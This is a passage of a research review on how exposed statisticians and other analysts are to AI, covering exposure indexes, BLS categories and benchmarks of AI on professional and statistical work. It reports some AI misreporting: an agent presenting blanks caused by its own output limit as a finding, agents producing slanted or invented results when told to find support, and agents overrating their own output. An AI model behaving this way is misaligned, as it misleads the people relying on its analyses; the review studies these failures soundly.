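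Actual use was far below the potential use estimated in the 2023 ratings. In computer and mathematical occupations, which include statisticians and data scientists, Anthropic found that a language model could speed up 94 per cent of the work, while Claude covered 33 per cent. Part of the gap may close as firms adopt the tools, but part may reflect legal limits, the need for people to check results, or tasks that models do badly. For instance, authorising drug refills is rated as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

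Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 per cent. Market research analysts (65 per cent) and financial and investment analysts (57 per cent) were also in the top ten. Thirty per cent of workers had no coverage.

The same report looked at early employment data and found no statistically significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since ChatGPT appeared. Workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

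### Scores for training and delegation

How people use AI today may be a poor guide to which tasks it will learn next. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink therefore rated tasks by how easily a developer could train a model on them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good attempts. This requires a cheap simulation of the task and a reliable way to grade the results.

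A language model assessed 17,951 O*NET tasks. The 44 per cent that need a physical body score zero. Each of the others gets a mark from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easy it is to verify the result, how quickly feedback arrives and whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect. The task's score is 100 × (S − 1)/9, where S is its average mark, so scores range from 0 to 100.

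Statistical assistants, who do clerical work with data, scored 72.0, the fifth highest of 894 occupations, behind data entry keyers, proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. If none of their tasks is physical, that score reflects an average mark of about 7.5 out of 10. People in all five occupations work on screens, follow rules and produce results that are easy to check. Scores rise from entry-level to mid-level positions, then fall towards the top, with executives lowest.

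Across all occupations, the new index correlates closely with the old one, β, at 0.91. But much of that agreement comes from physical work, which both indexes rate as having little exposure. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only non-physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and with the human-rated version of β it was slightly below zero. The indexes disagree mostly about research, engineering and writing, where a model may save a lot of time on work that is hard to grade.

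Some steps of a statistician's analysis are probably easier to check than others. A developer can check whether a program links two files correctly. It is much harder to write a marking scheme for choosing which quantity to estimate, because two competent statisticians may choose differently and the data can't show which choice is right.

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for evidence that people had gone beyond asking AI for help. Many users of AI agents write "skills", short files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work, and some publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Writing a procedure for an agent shows more commitment than asking a chatbot a single question. Lee and colleagues call this delegated exposure.

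One study began with 3.8 million files and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates, files in other languages and files unrelated to work. It then used software to measure how similar in meaning each file's description was to each O*NET task, and averaged the similarities for each of 748 occupations. The results resembled ratings of what AI can technically do more than records of what people use chatbots for.

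Delegated exposure rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require a master's or more. Statisticians and data scientists share many tasks but are in different groups, because statisticians usually enter with a master's and data scientists with a bachelor's.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. Highly paid experts may do work that nobody can specify in advance, or they may be able to specify it and choose not to. The second explanation would fit Abbott's account of professions that guard their knowledge. The fall may also reflect which skills get published. Most people who publish skills are technically adept early adopters, and a hospital statistician who writes a skill for handling patient records has good reason to keep it private. The same pattern appeared in a second collection of skills from the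 AI agent Manus's marketplace, but that collection also contains only what people chose to share.

### Scores for analytical occupations

The table gives scores for eight analytical occupations on three of the newer measures. A "≤" means the occupation is not on the measure's published list of the most exposed occupations, so its score is at most the figure shown.

| Occupation | Microsoft (0 to 1) | Anthropic (% of job) | Reinforcement learning (0 to 100) |
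|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 0.39 | ≤57 | ≤70.2 |
| Statistical assistants | 0.36 | ≤57 | 72.0 |
| Data scientists | 0.36 | ≤57 | ≤70.2 |
| Market research analysts | 0.35 | 65 | ≤70.2 |
| Financial analysts | ≤0.34 | 57 | ≤70.2 |
| Statisticians | ≤0.34 | ≤57 | ≤70.2 |
| Economists | ≤0.34 | ≤57 | ≤70.2 |
| Actuaries | ≤0.34 | ≤57 | ≤70.2 |

The columns use different scales, so the numbers in a row are not comparable. They do not show, for example, that market research analysts are twice as exposed to Claude as to Copilot. The Microsoft column uses the 2025 version of the measure, which the company later revised to handle physical tasks better.

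The three rankings differ a lot. No occupation is on all three lists of the most exposed. Financial analysts are in Anthropic's top ten but outside Microsoft's top 40, and the reverse is true of mathematicians.

The two rankings probably differ because of their data and scoring methods. Microsoft used conversations from 2024 with a free consumer chatbot, while Anthropic's records run into 2025 and include requests that companies' own software sends to Claude automatically. A bank that runs thousands of filings through Claude each night would appear only in Anthropic's records. Microsoft also lowers a score when the AI fails to complete the task. Anthropic raises it when people hand over the whole task, which is more likely for a standard financial report than for a proof.

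Exposure scores also depend on how AI use is matched to jobs. Anthropic links a conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles, and each task belongs to a particular occupation. But a request for help with a regression looks much the same whether it comes from a statistician, an economist or a data scientist. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that more than 30 occupations have their own separately worded programming task, and nobody reading a conversation could tell which one the user had in mind. Microsoft avoids this problem by matching conversations to broad activities, so that one conversation counts towards every occupation that shares the activity, but this makes statisticians and data scientists hard to tell apart.

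Such sorting is especially likely to undercount statisticians' use of AI because there are so few statisticians. If the matching system assigns their requests to data scientists, statisticians' own tasks may fall below the minimum usage threshold and appear untouched by AI. Their absence from the top of all three lists is therefore weak evidence that they are safer than the jobs near them in the table.

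Statistical assistants rank high on two of the lists, and the reinforcement-learning index comes closest to measuring automation. This fits the theoretical case in which a senior job remains intact while the assistant's job disappears, but exposure scores can't show that this has happened.

A job's rank can also depend on whether the score measures what AI could do in that job or how much AI is currently used there. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* mentions several clerical and administrative occupations that rank high on potential but low on current use.

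### How far to trust the ratings

Exposure scores depend a great deal on who does the rating, which should matter little if they measure a property of the job. Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico had three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) label the same O*NET tasks using the E0, E1 and E2 rule. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, the models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, depending on the comparison.

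Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their ratings with two more models and got occupation scores that correlated at about 0.97 with the originals. This agreement is much better, perhaps because eight detailed questions leave less room for interpretation than one hypothetical question about halving time. But the zeros for physical tasks again account for some of this agreement, since the models agreed on those about 94 per cent of the time. Models that learned from similar text may also share mistakes, so agreement between them is only a modest test of accuracy.

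Usage records depend less on opinion, but they do depend on who the users are. Yin and Ogut (2026) compared the people behind Claude's conversations with the American workforce in *Who Uses AI?*. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of jobs but account for 32 per cent of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52 per cent in its business channel, roughly nine and fifteen times their share of the workforce.

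Yin and Ogut rebuilt an exposure score like Anthropic's ten times, changing only the source of the conversations and keeping the same task ratings, employment records and statistical method. The estimated relationship between exposure and employment varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching between Claude's consumer and business channels reversed its sign.

They then divided each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform. If an occupation has nine times as many conversations as expected for its size, its score is divided by nine. This reduced the estimated relationship with employment by 93 per cent for Claude and by 42 per cent for Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce.

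The correction may go too far. Analysts may use Claude heavily because it is good at their tasks, in which case heavy use is a sign of exposure and dividing by it discards useful information. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range. The range is wide for analytical jobs because analysts took up AI early, so a ranking based on data scientists' share of Claude conversations partly measures how much they like Claude.

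Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings are also old. Anthropic acknowledges that they reflect what language models could do in early 2023, before the agents that now carry out a whole analysis. Observed exposure has the same problem, because it excludes tasks that the 2023 raters thought impossible, however often people now use Claude for them. This has mattered little so far, since such tasks made up only 3 per cent of recorded use, but the share could grow as agents take on longer work.

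O*NET describes jobs imperfectly. The AI company Cohere (2026) criticizes it for having no separate category for data workers, whose labour goes into building AI systems. New tasks also take time to enter the official description of an old job. If statisticians now spend much of the week reviewing an agent's code, a task list from before agents will omit the work that AI created, and the exposure score will be too high.

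A deeper problem is that exposure scores treat tasks as separate and interchangeable. Importance weights help a little, but they can't show whether one task is pointless without another. Suppose two analysts each have half of their tasks exposed. AI takes over the coding that got one of them hired and the tidying of data columns that kept the other from designing studies. Both have an exposure score of 0.50, but Autor and Thompson's argument implies that their pay should move in opposite directions. A score also can't show whether an employer could separate the exposed tasks from the others, which Garicano and colleagues consider decisive.

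Finally, Microsoft and Anthropic are measuring products that they sell. This could bias the scores in either direction, because a high score advertises the product to employers but may frighten their staff. A more definite limitation is that each company sees only how its own customers use AI, so its scores leave out tasks that people do with another firm's AI. Outsiders can't read the underlying conversations, but both companies publish their results in enough detail for Yin and Ogut to have tested them.

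### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the scores

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. The categories combine five measures. Three, from Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, cover what AI could do. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, cover how people use it.

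Because the scales differ, BLS replaced every score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower on the same measure. It took the median rank across the three theoretical measures and, separately, across the two measures of use. It then used a clustering program to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high categories.

A hypothetical occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 has a median of 0.80, so one extreme measure can't push it to the top. If its ranks on the two measures of use are 0.90 and 0.50, the median is their average, 0.70, which hides the disagreement. This matters for occupations such as financial analysts, on whom Anthropic and Microsoft differ.

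The five measures are also less independent than they look. All five rely on O*NET, and three depend on Eloundou and colleagues' rule. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the rule with a different language model, and Anthropic uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to decide which tasks can count. A mistake in the rule would affect all three measures.

BLS acknowledges most of the limits. It says the categories don't forecast employment, wages, productivity or the adoption of AI, and don't distinguish automation from augmentation. It adds that its theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and that none of the five accounts for how tasks depend on one another. Because the categories are relative, an occupation could move from very high to high without any change in its own exposure if others overtook it.

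According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the very high category. They include web developers, whose numbers BLS expects to grow by nearly 4 per cent by 2035, and customer service representatives, whose numbers it expects to fall by 5 per cent. BLS projects 35 per cent growth for data scientists, partly because firms want people to build AI systems.

According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) use estimates of exposure to choose which occupations to study more closely. They then read further research and interview experts, and they adjust an employment projection only where they find convincing evidence of a change.

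## Tests of AI on whole professional assignments

Exposure scores are based on opinions about what AI could do with a task, or on records of what people have asked it to do, so they don't measure the quality of the finished work. Since 2025, several groups have tested this more directly by giving AI systems real assignments and evaluating the results, usually with human judges. The best published scores range from about 16 per cent on one test to more than 70 per cent on two others.

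To build such a test from the reminder study, a tester would ask the hospital statistician for the managers' request, the booking records and the final report the managers accepted. An AI agent would get the request and the records and write its own report, which judges would compare with hers. The tester would also have to decide how much background to give the agent and what counts as a pass, and both decisions affect the score considerably.

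### Comparison with an expert's work

OpenAI's test, GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The occupations are in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, experienced professionals designed the tasks. For example, a task might be to analyse three financial reports and summarise the risks in a slide deck. A task can take a person seven to nine hours. A human expert compares the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which.

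The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 12.4 per cent. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model scored 47.6 per cent, and in December GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent. According to Towards AI, GPT-5.2 worked about 11 times as fast as the professionals, at less than 1 per cent of the cost.

Because ties count in the AI's favour, it needs more than 50 per cent to match people, though commentators tend to treat 50 per cent as the threshold. If judges call a tie in a share t of comparisons, two equally good professionals would each win (1 − t)/2 of them, and would each win or tie (1 + t)/2. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, the AI therefore needs 60 per cent to match people. GPT-5.2's result is above the matching score unless more than about 42 per cent of comparisons were ties.

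A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose a hospital has AI write ten reports, and seven are at least as good as the statistician's. The other three might just have weaker charts, or they might have the wrong answer, and the hospital's managers wouldn't know which three.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, keeps a newer ranking called GDPval-AA. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. The points are Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess, and are based on comparisons between models. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means the leader would win about 51 per cent of the time. The ranking doesn't show how often either model would beat a professional. The December 2025 figure is still the one to use for that, though OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

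### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, took most of its assignments from the freelance market. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, each with its brief, input files and finished deliverable. After checking and filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including data analysis but also architecture, animation, game development and audio production. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

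Three people independently compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the AI's work must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and a reasonable client must be willing to accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall below a professional standard.

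In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results, from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 per cent.

Many news reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The 16.1 per cent figure is consistent with 35 passes out of 218, and the final score with 38 out of 240.

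Part of the rise from six projects to 38 comes from more favorable test conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original tests limited AI use to $30 per project. In 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. An employer could provide the same conditions, so the newer figure is probably more realistic.

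The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable. That is long enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client ordered, but it may not be long enough to find an error that triggers no warning in a data analysis, such as a script that drops every patient without a mobile number. The judges' agreement rate of 94.4 per cent is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because almost every deliverable failed. Two judges who each rejected 97 per cent of deliverables at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time.

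Could AI do the judging? The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human pass rate on earlier models, about 3 per cent. It then scored two newer ones:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge therefore overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. One project shows how such a judge can go wrong. A client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. Anyone who opened the model in the design software would see the mismatch, but AI judges are still bad at operating that software. A hospital that used one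 AI system to check another's reports might have a similar problem.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because the testers keep 230 of the 240 projects secret so that developers can't train models on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviews AI tests, labels its *Remote Labor Index* page "Not enough info".

### Work inside an organisation

Freelance projects suit testing because the folder contains everything the freelancer needed, whereas employees usually have to look for what they need. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tasks for AI developers, built APEX-Agents to resemble office work more closely. It gives AI agents assignments of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, which require working across Google's office programs. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top score in late September 2026, with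 75.5 per cent. Opus 5.5 followed with 73.5 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error of almost five points. The best score on a related accounting test was 61.8 per cent. The leaderboard has no scores for human bankers or accountants, so the 75.5 per cent can't be read as the share of assignments a bank would accept.

Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work. The researcher Anson Ho first tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed every task. A larger test in October 2026 gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

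In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 per cent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the employee standard.

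The most instructive failure for a statistician was in research design. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. Everything ran as programmed, but GPT-6 Astra reported the blanks caused by its own limit as an important finding about the models' abilities. A statistician would make the same mistake by counting clinics whose records failed to load as clinics with no missed appointments.

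In graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crowded a chart with so much that it didn't communicate anything clearly. Models also proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

Epoch had removed one task before the test. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so the organisation now partly automates that step. This is useful evidence, since few tests change how the testers work. Because that task was left out, the 65 per cent is an average over tasks that AI hadn't yet mastered. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as AI masters them, the average could stay near 65 per cent while AI takes over more of the work.

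### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the AI system gets | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A task designed by a professional | Comparisons that AI wins or ties against a professional | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Projects as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | A task spread over several office programs | Mercor's score, without a human comparison | 75.5% (September 2026) |
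| Epoch AI | A new employee's background material | Marking points met, with 100% needed to pass | 65% (October 2026) |

Differences between models do not explain the gap between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval, but Scale Labs gives it at most 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. The projects in their Remote Labor Index require far more drawing, filming and 3D modelling. A low score on the index is therefore weaker evidence about AI's ability to do analysts' work than about its ability to do animators' work.

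A freelance project often consists of several files that have to match, and one bad file can ruin the whole project. In the 2025 round, 36 per cent of AI deliverables were incomplete and 18 per cent included corrupted files. If a project had ten requirements and AI met each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would earn 90 per cent of the marks on average but meet all ten requirements on only 35 per cent of projects (0.9^10). Epoch's results show the same pattern, as AI earned two-thirds of the marks but produced no finished work.

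The standards in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ less than their wording suggests, because judges in both see a professional's work. Still, an expert can prefer one of two reports even if he would have sent both back, while a paying client would also expect the better report to be usable.

Missing background explains some of Epoch's results, but not the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the testers made sure each folder contained enough information. No one has varied the background, the completeness and the pass mark separately on the same set of assignments, so the size of each effect is a matter of judgment.

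A model can also score highly because it was trained on similar questions. Mercor added new questions to two public tests and published both sets of results. On a test of hard web searches, GPT-6 Sol fell from 89.4 per cent on the original questions to 63.2 per cent on the extended version. On a test of reading scientific charts, GPT-6 Astra fell from 95.8 to 85.1 per cent. The new questions may be harder, but developers may also have trained their models on material close to the old ones.

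### Which assignments AI completes

In the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on jobs that took freelancers longer. Models finished some coding and digital art jobs in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game.

How clearly a task is specified is a better predictor of how well AI will do it. In Epoch's tests, the leading models did best on coding and data analysis, where the task was well defined, and worst where they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgment. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

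Agents also do better when they can check their own work. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't see or hear the flaws in what they had made. The agents' successes in 2025 included writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts, and agents can inspect text and code directly. They also succeeded at some audio and image work. The second, critical agent that the testers added in 2026 improved results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output.

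Analysts do a lot of work that suits AI. Once someone has settled the question, much of the coding, the standard charts and the first draft of the report are text or code with a clear specification. Deciding whether the records can answer the question suits AI less, because a faulty analysis can look just like a sound one.

### What the assignments leave out

Every assignment in these tests begins after somebody has decided it is worth doing and put the request into words. These steps are often the hard part for the hospital statistician, who might tell her managers that a different study would be more useful.

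Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and they acknowledge that an AI system could score 100 per cent and still do worse than people at such work. They excluded work that nobody can judge until later as well, giving the example of search-engine optimisation, where the client has to wait to see whether a website attracts more visitors. The same rule would seem to exclude a sales forecast. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

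These tests also hold no one accountable for the result. A judge who passes a flawed report loses nothing, and the agent that wrote it won't have to explain to a manager why two clinics are missing. Garicano and colleagues would expect an employer to keep a person to answer for the work even if AI passed every test. But the employer might need fewer of these people if each could answer for more reports.

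## Tests of AI on statistical analysis

A judge who spends ten minutes on an AI-written report can miss a wrong number. Tests of single steps in an analysis catch more errors, because the tester usually has the correct answer or can compare hundreds of analyses of the same data. Most of these tests used models from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, several releases older than those on sale by December. Their scores are therefore a better guide to which steps are hard than to how often AI gets them right today.

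### Questions, plans and data

The test closest to the hospital statistician's work is reported in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). It used records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, for which a published analysis and its code already existed. The researchers did 27 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a chat window, a coding tool and a more independent mode called Cowork. In nine runs, Claude had to propose research questions. In another nine, it wrote a statistical plan based on stated aims and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan the researchers had written.

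Two graders scored the 18 proposed questions at 4.2 out of 5 for clinical importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. A third of the questions concerned whether patients had completed their first course of injections, which was the most prominent yes-or-no column in the dataset. The more original questions, about withheld injections or ethnic differences, scored only 2.0 for feasibility because the records lacked the necessary variables. All nine plans used suitable methods for studying the time until an event.

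Proposing a question from a dataset is easier than finding out what a manager wants to know. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test in which researchers plant faults and patterns in tables of data, points to part of the difficulty. A request in business language often has to be translated into a statistical procedure, while a data scientist tends to name the procedure in the request and so has already done some of the analysis.

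AI can also collect published data. In *Deep Research on a Loop*, Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026) had agents update a database of tax breaks in eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. The agents filled in all 22 descriptive fields but left marked gaps in the six types of numerical estimate. The work cost about as much as a few hours of a research assistant's time. A randomised trial of appointment reminders would be harder for AI to run, because somebody would have to persuade the clinics to take part.

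AI models get mixed results on data cleaning. On *SleuthBench*, six models answered 83.8 per cent of questions about data quality correctly, and the weakest answered 77.6 per cent correctly. The score fell to 64.6 per cent when it also included questions about how the columns affect the outcome. The models were much better at noticing faulty data in a column than at noticing, for example, that reminders worked only for younger patients.

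AI also made mistakes in choosing which records to analyze. Wu and colleagues found that all six runs that planned and executed an analysis in the chat and coding modes left out 184 of the 5,978 cases in one group. The filter used a strict inequality, which excluded cases exactly at the limit. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed the mistake, because every run repeated it.

### Writing the code

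*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) provides the best evidence on coding. It tested six major models as chatbots and as agents on 40 tasks in the statistical languages Stata, R and Python. Chatbots only wrote the script, while agents could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop. Agents completed 97 per cent of the tasks and chatbots 84 per cent, and most of the improvement came from letting the chatbot revise its script. An agent's run cost 3.4 times as much as a chatbot's, but each additional correct answer cost only between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model.

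Galiani and colleagues also separated silent failures from loud ones, in which the script doesn't run or doesn't return every result. Agents removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones.

The chatbots failed on 16 of every 100 tasks and the agents on 3. If the agents avoided every loud failure and exactly half of the silent ones, then about 10 of the chatbots' failures were loud and 6 were silent, and all 3 of the agents' failures were silent.

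The agent makes fewer mistakes than the chatbot, but a larger share of them need a statistician to find. A hospital manager with no training in statistics would have noticed the ten failures that produced no answer, but none of the three remaining mistakes would look unusual to him.

A whole analysis also involves more than one script. If the reminder study needed ten tasks of this difficulty and errors were independent, about 26 per cent of such studies would contain at least one silent failure (1 − 0.97^10). Errors may cluster in the harder studies, which would lower that figure, but a study may also need more than ten scripts, which would raise it.

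The 40 tasks came with clear instructions. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less tidy task, which was to rewrite the analysis code of 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, more than 85 per cent of the new estimates had the same sign as the original, and more than 70 per cent fell within the original's 95 per cent confidence interval. GPT-5.4 did best, but its results depended heavily on the software that connected it to files and tools. When an agent missed the published estimate, it may have made a mistake, or the description of the method may have been too vague.

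### Choosing the method

A script can do what its writer intended and still use the wrong statistical test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents 425 tasks built from economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching material. Each task gives an agent a scientific question and a dataset. The agent has to choose a method, calculate a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) and decide whether the effect is significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

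GPT-5.4 reached the reference conclusion on 92.9 per cent of the 203 easy tasks but only 58.3 per cent of the 222 hard ones. The hard tasks needed more specialised statistical models or contained planted problems such as extreme values. Each task had only two possible conclusions, so random guessing would be right half the time on average.

A stricter score also required a p-value close to the reference value, and GPT-5.4 met this standard 30.5 per cent of the time on the hard tasks. The range allowed was fairly generous. For a reference value of 0.05, anything between about 0.014 and 0.14 counted as close. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's correct conclusions on hard tasks therefore came from analyses with noticeably different p-values. Some of those analyses may have been reasonable, since more than one method is often defensible.

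One of GPT-5.4's failures is hard to excuse in that way. It was asked to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the purity of the tissue sample. An ordinary linear regression shows a strong relationship because of a few extreme values, but a rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to them, shows no significant relationship. GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme values and used the linear regression anyway.

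Training can reduce this weakness. Miao and colleagues trained a small open model on simulated datasets with known correct answers, and its score on the hard tasks rose from 51.5 to 65.8 per cent, above GPT-5.4's. This supports Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's idea that AI will learn fastest where a developer can grade the answer automatically. General models released since then are therefore likely to choose tests better than GPT-5.4 did.

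Other evidence suggests slower progress. According to *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), better models misread the task or pick the wrong variables less often, but they still choose unsuitable methods and misjudge how variables are related. On the 30 open-ended modelling tasks in *StatABench* (2026), advanced agents scored only 61.86 out of 100, and most of the differences between models came from choosing the wrong statistical tool or misinterpreting results.

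When several methods are defensible, the choice of method can change the conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 complete analyses with four models, two from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family and two from the Chinese Qwen3 family. For each of three datasets, the models tested one hypothesis, for example that football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) in advance so that all the runs on a dataset answered the same question.

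The runs often disagreed anyway. Some valid analyses found that watching television news ties people's policy views more closely to their ideology, while others found the opposite. The analyses differed in how many other variables they controlled for, how they calculated uncertainty and whether they pooled several election years.

Bertran and colleagues wrote five versions of the agent's instructions, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the agent to hunt for supporting results. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points from the first of these to the second, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect.

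A separate AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those told to look for support, for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. This narrowed the gap between results under different instructions but didn't close it, because many of the slanted analyses used methods that were each acceptable on their own. A manager who wants the reminder scheme to look good could order twenty analyses in an afternoon and keep the most favorable one.

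### Comparison with human analysts

Human analysts often disagree just as much, so these results don't clearly distinguish AI from people. When 29 human teams analysed the same football data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, made the most direct comparison between AI and human researchers. In an earlier project, 164 research teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions 158 times. The table shows the estimated yearly percentage change in each quantity. "Spread" is the width of the range that holds the middle 80 per cent of estimates.

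| Quantity | Human median | AI median | Human spread | AI spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realised bid-ask spread (a trading cost) | 0.0 | −0.2 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realised bid-ask spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Share of client trades made by market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
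| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

AI estimates varied less than those of the human teams on five of the six questions. One reason is that GPT-5.2 made fewer huge errors on those questions. One human team, for example, reported that clients' realised spread was falling by more than six million per cent a year. But GPT-5.2 also tried fewer approaches. It usually measured change by fitting a straight-line trend, while the human teams were more evenly divided between that and averaging period-to-period changes. GPT-5.2 hardly ever used daily data, and it rarely removed extreme values or data from the opening and closing periods of the trading day.

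The experiment may exaggerate this last difference. The trading data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description of the dataset, and the code ran on the researchers' computer. An analyst who can open the file might see an absurd price and remove it, but GPT-5.2 could not look at the data.

The question about market orders is a worrying exception, because answering it took little more than counting trades that the dataset had already labelled. Yet at least a tenth of the AI runs reported that the share of market orders was growing by 120 per cent or more a year, which no share could sustain for long. These results look more like silent failures than differences of professional opinion.

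Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human results an AI "error", but they don't assume the humans were right. To check whether weak human teams explained the gap, they repeated the comparison with only the eight teams that had the strongest records, fully reproducible code and the best reviews. The differences remained largely the same.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar experiment on ten years of trades in a large American stock fund, this time with agents that could read the data. They used 150 Claude agents and paid $1,558 for about 25 hours of running time. The original human project took about 27 years of combined work.

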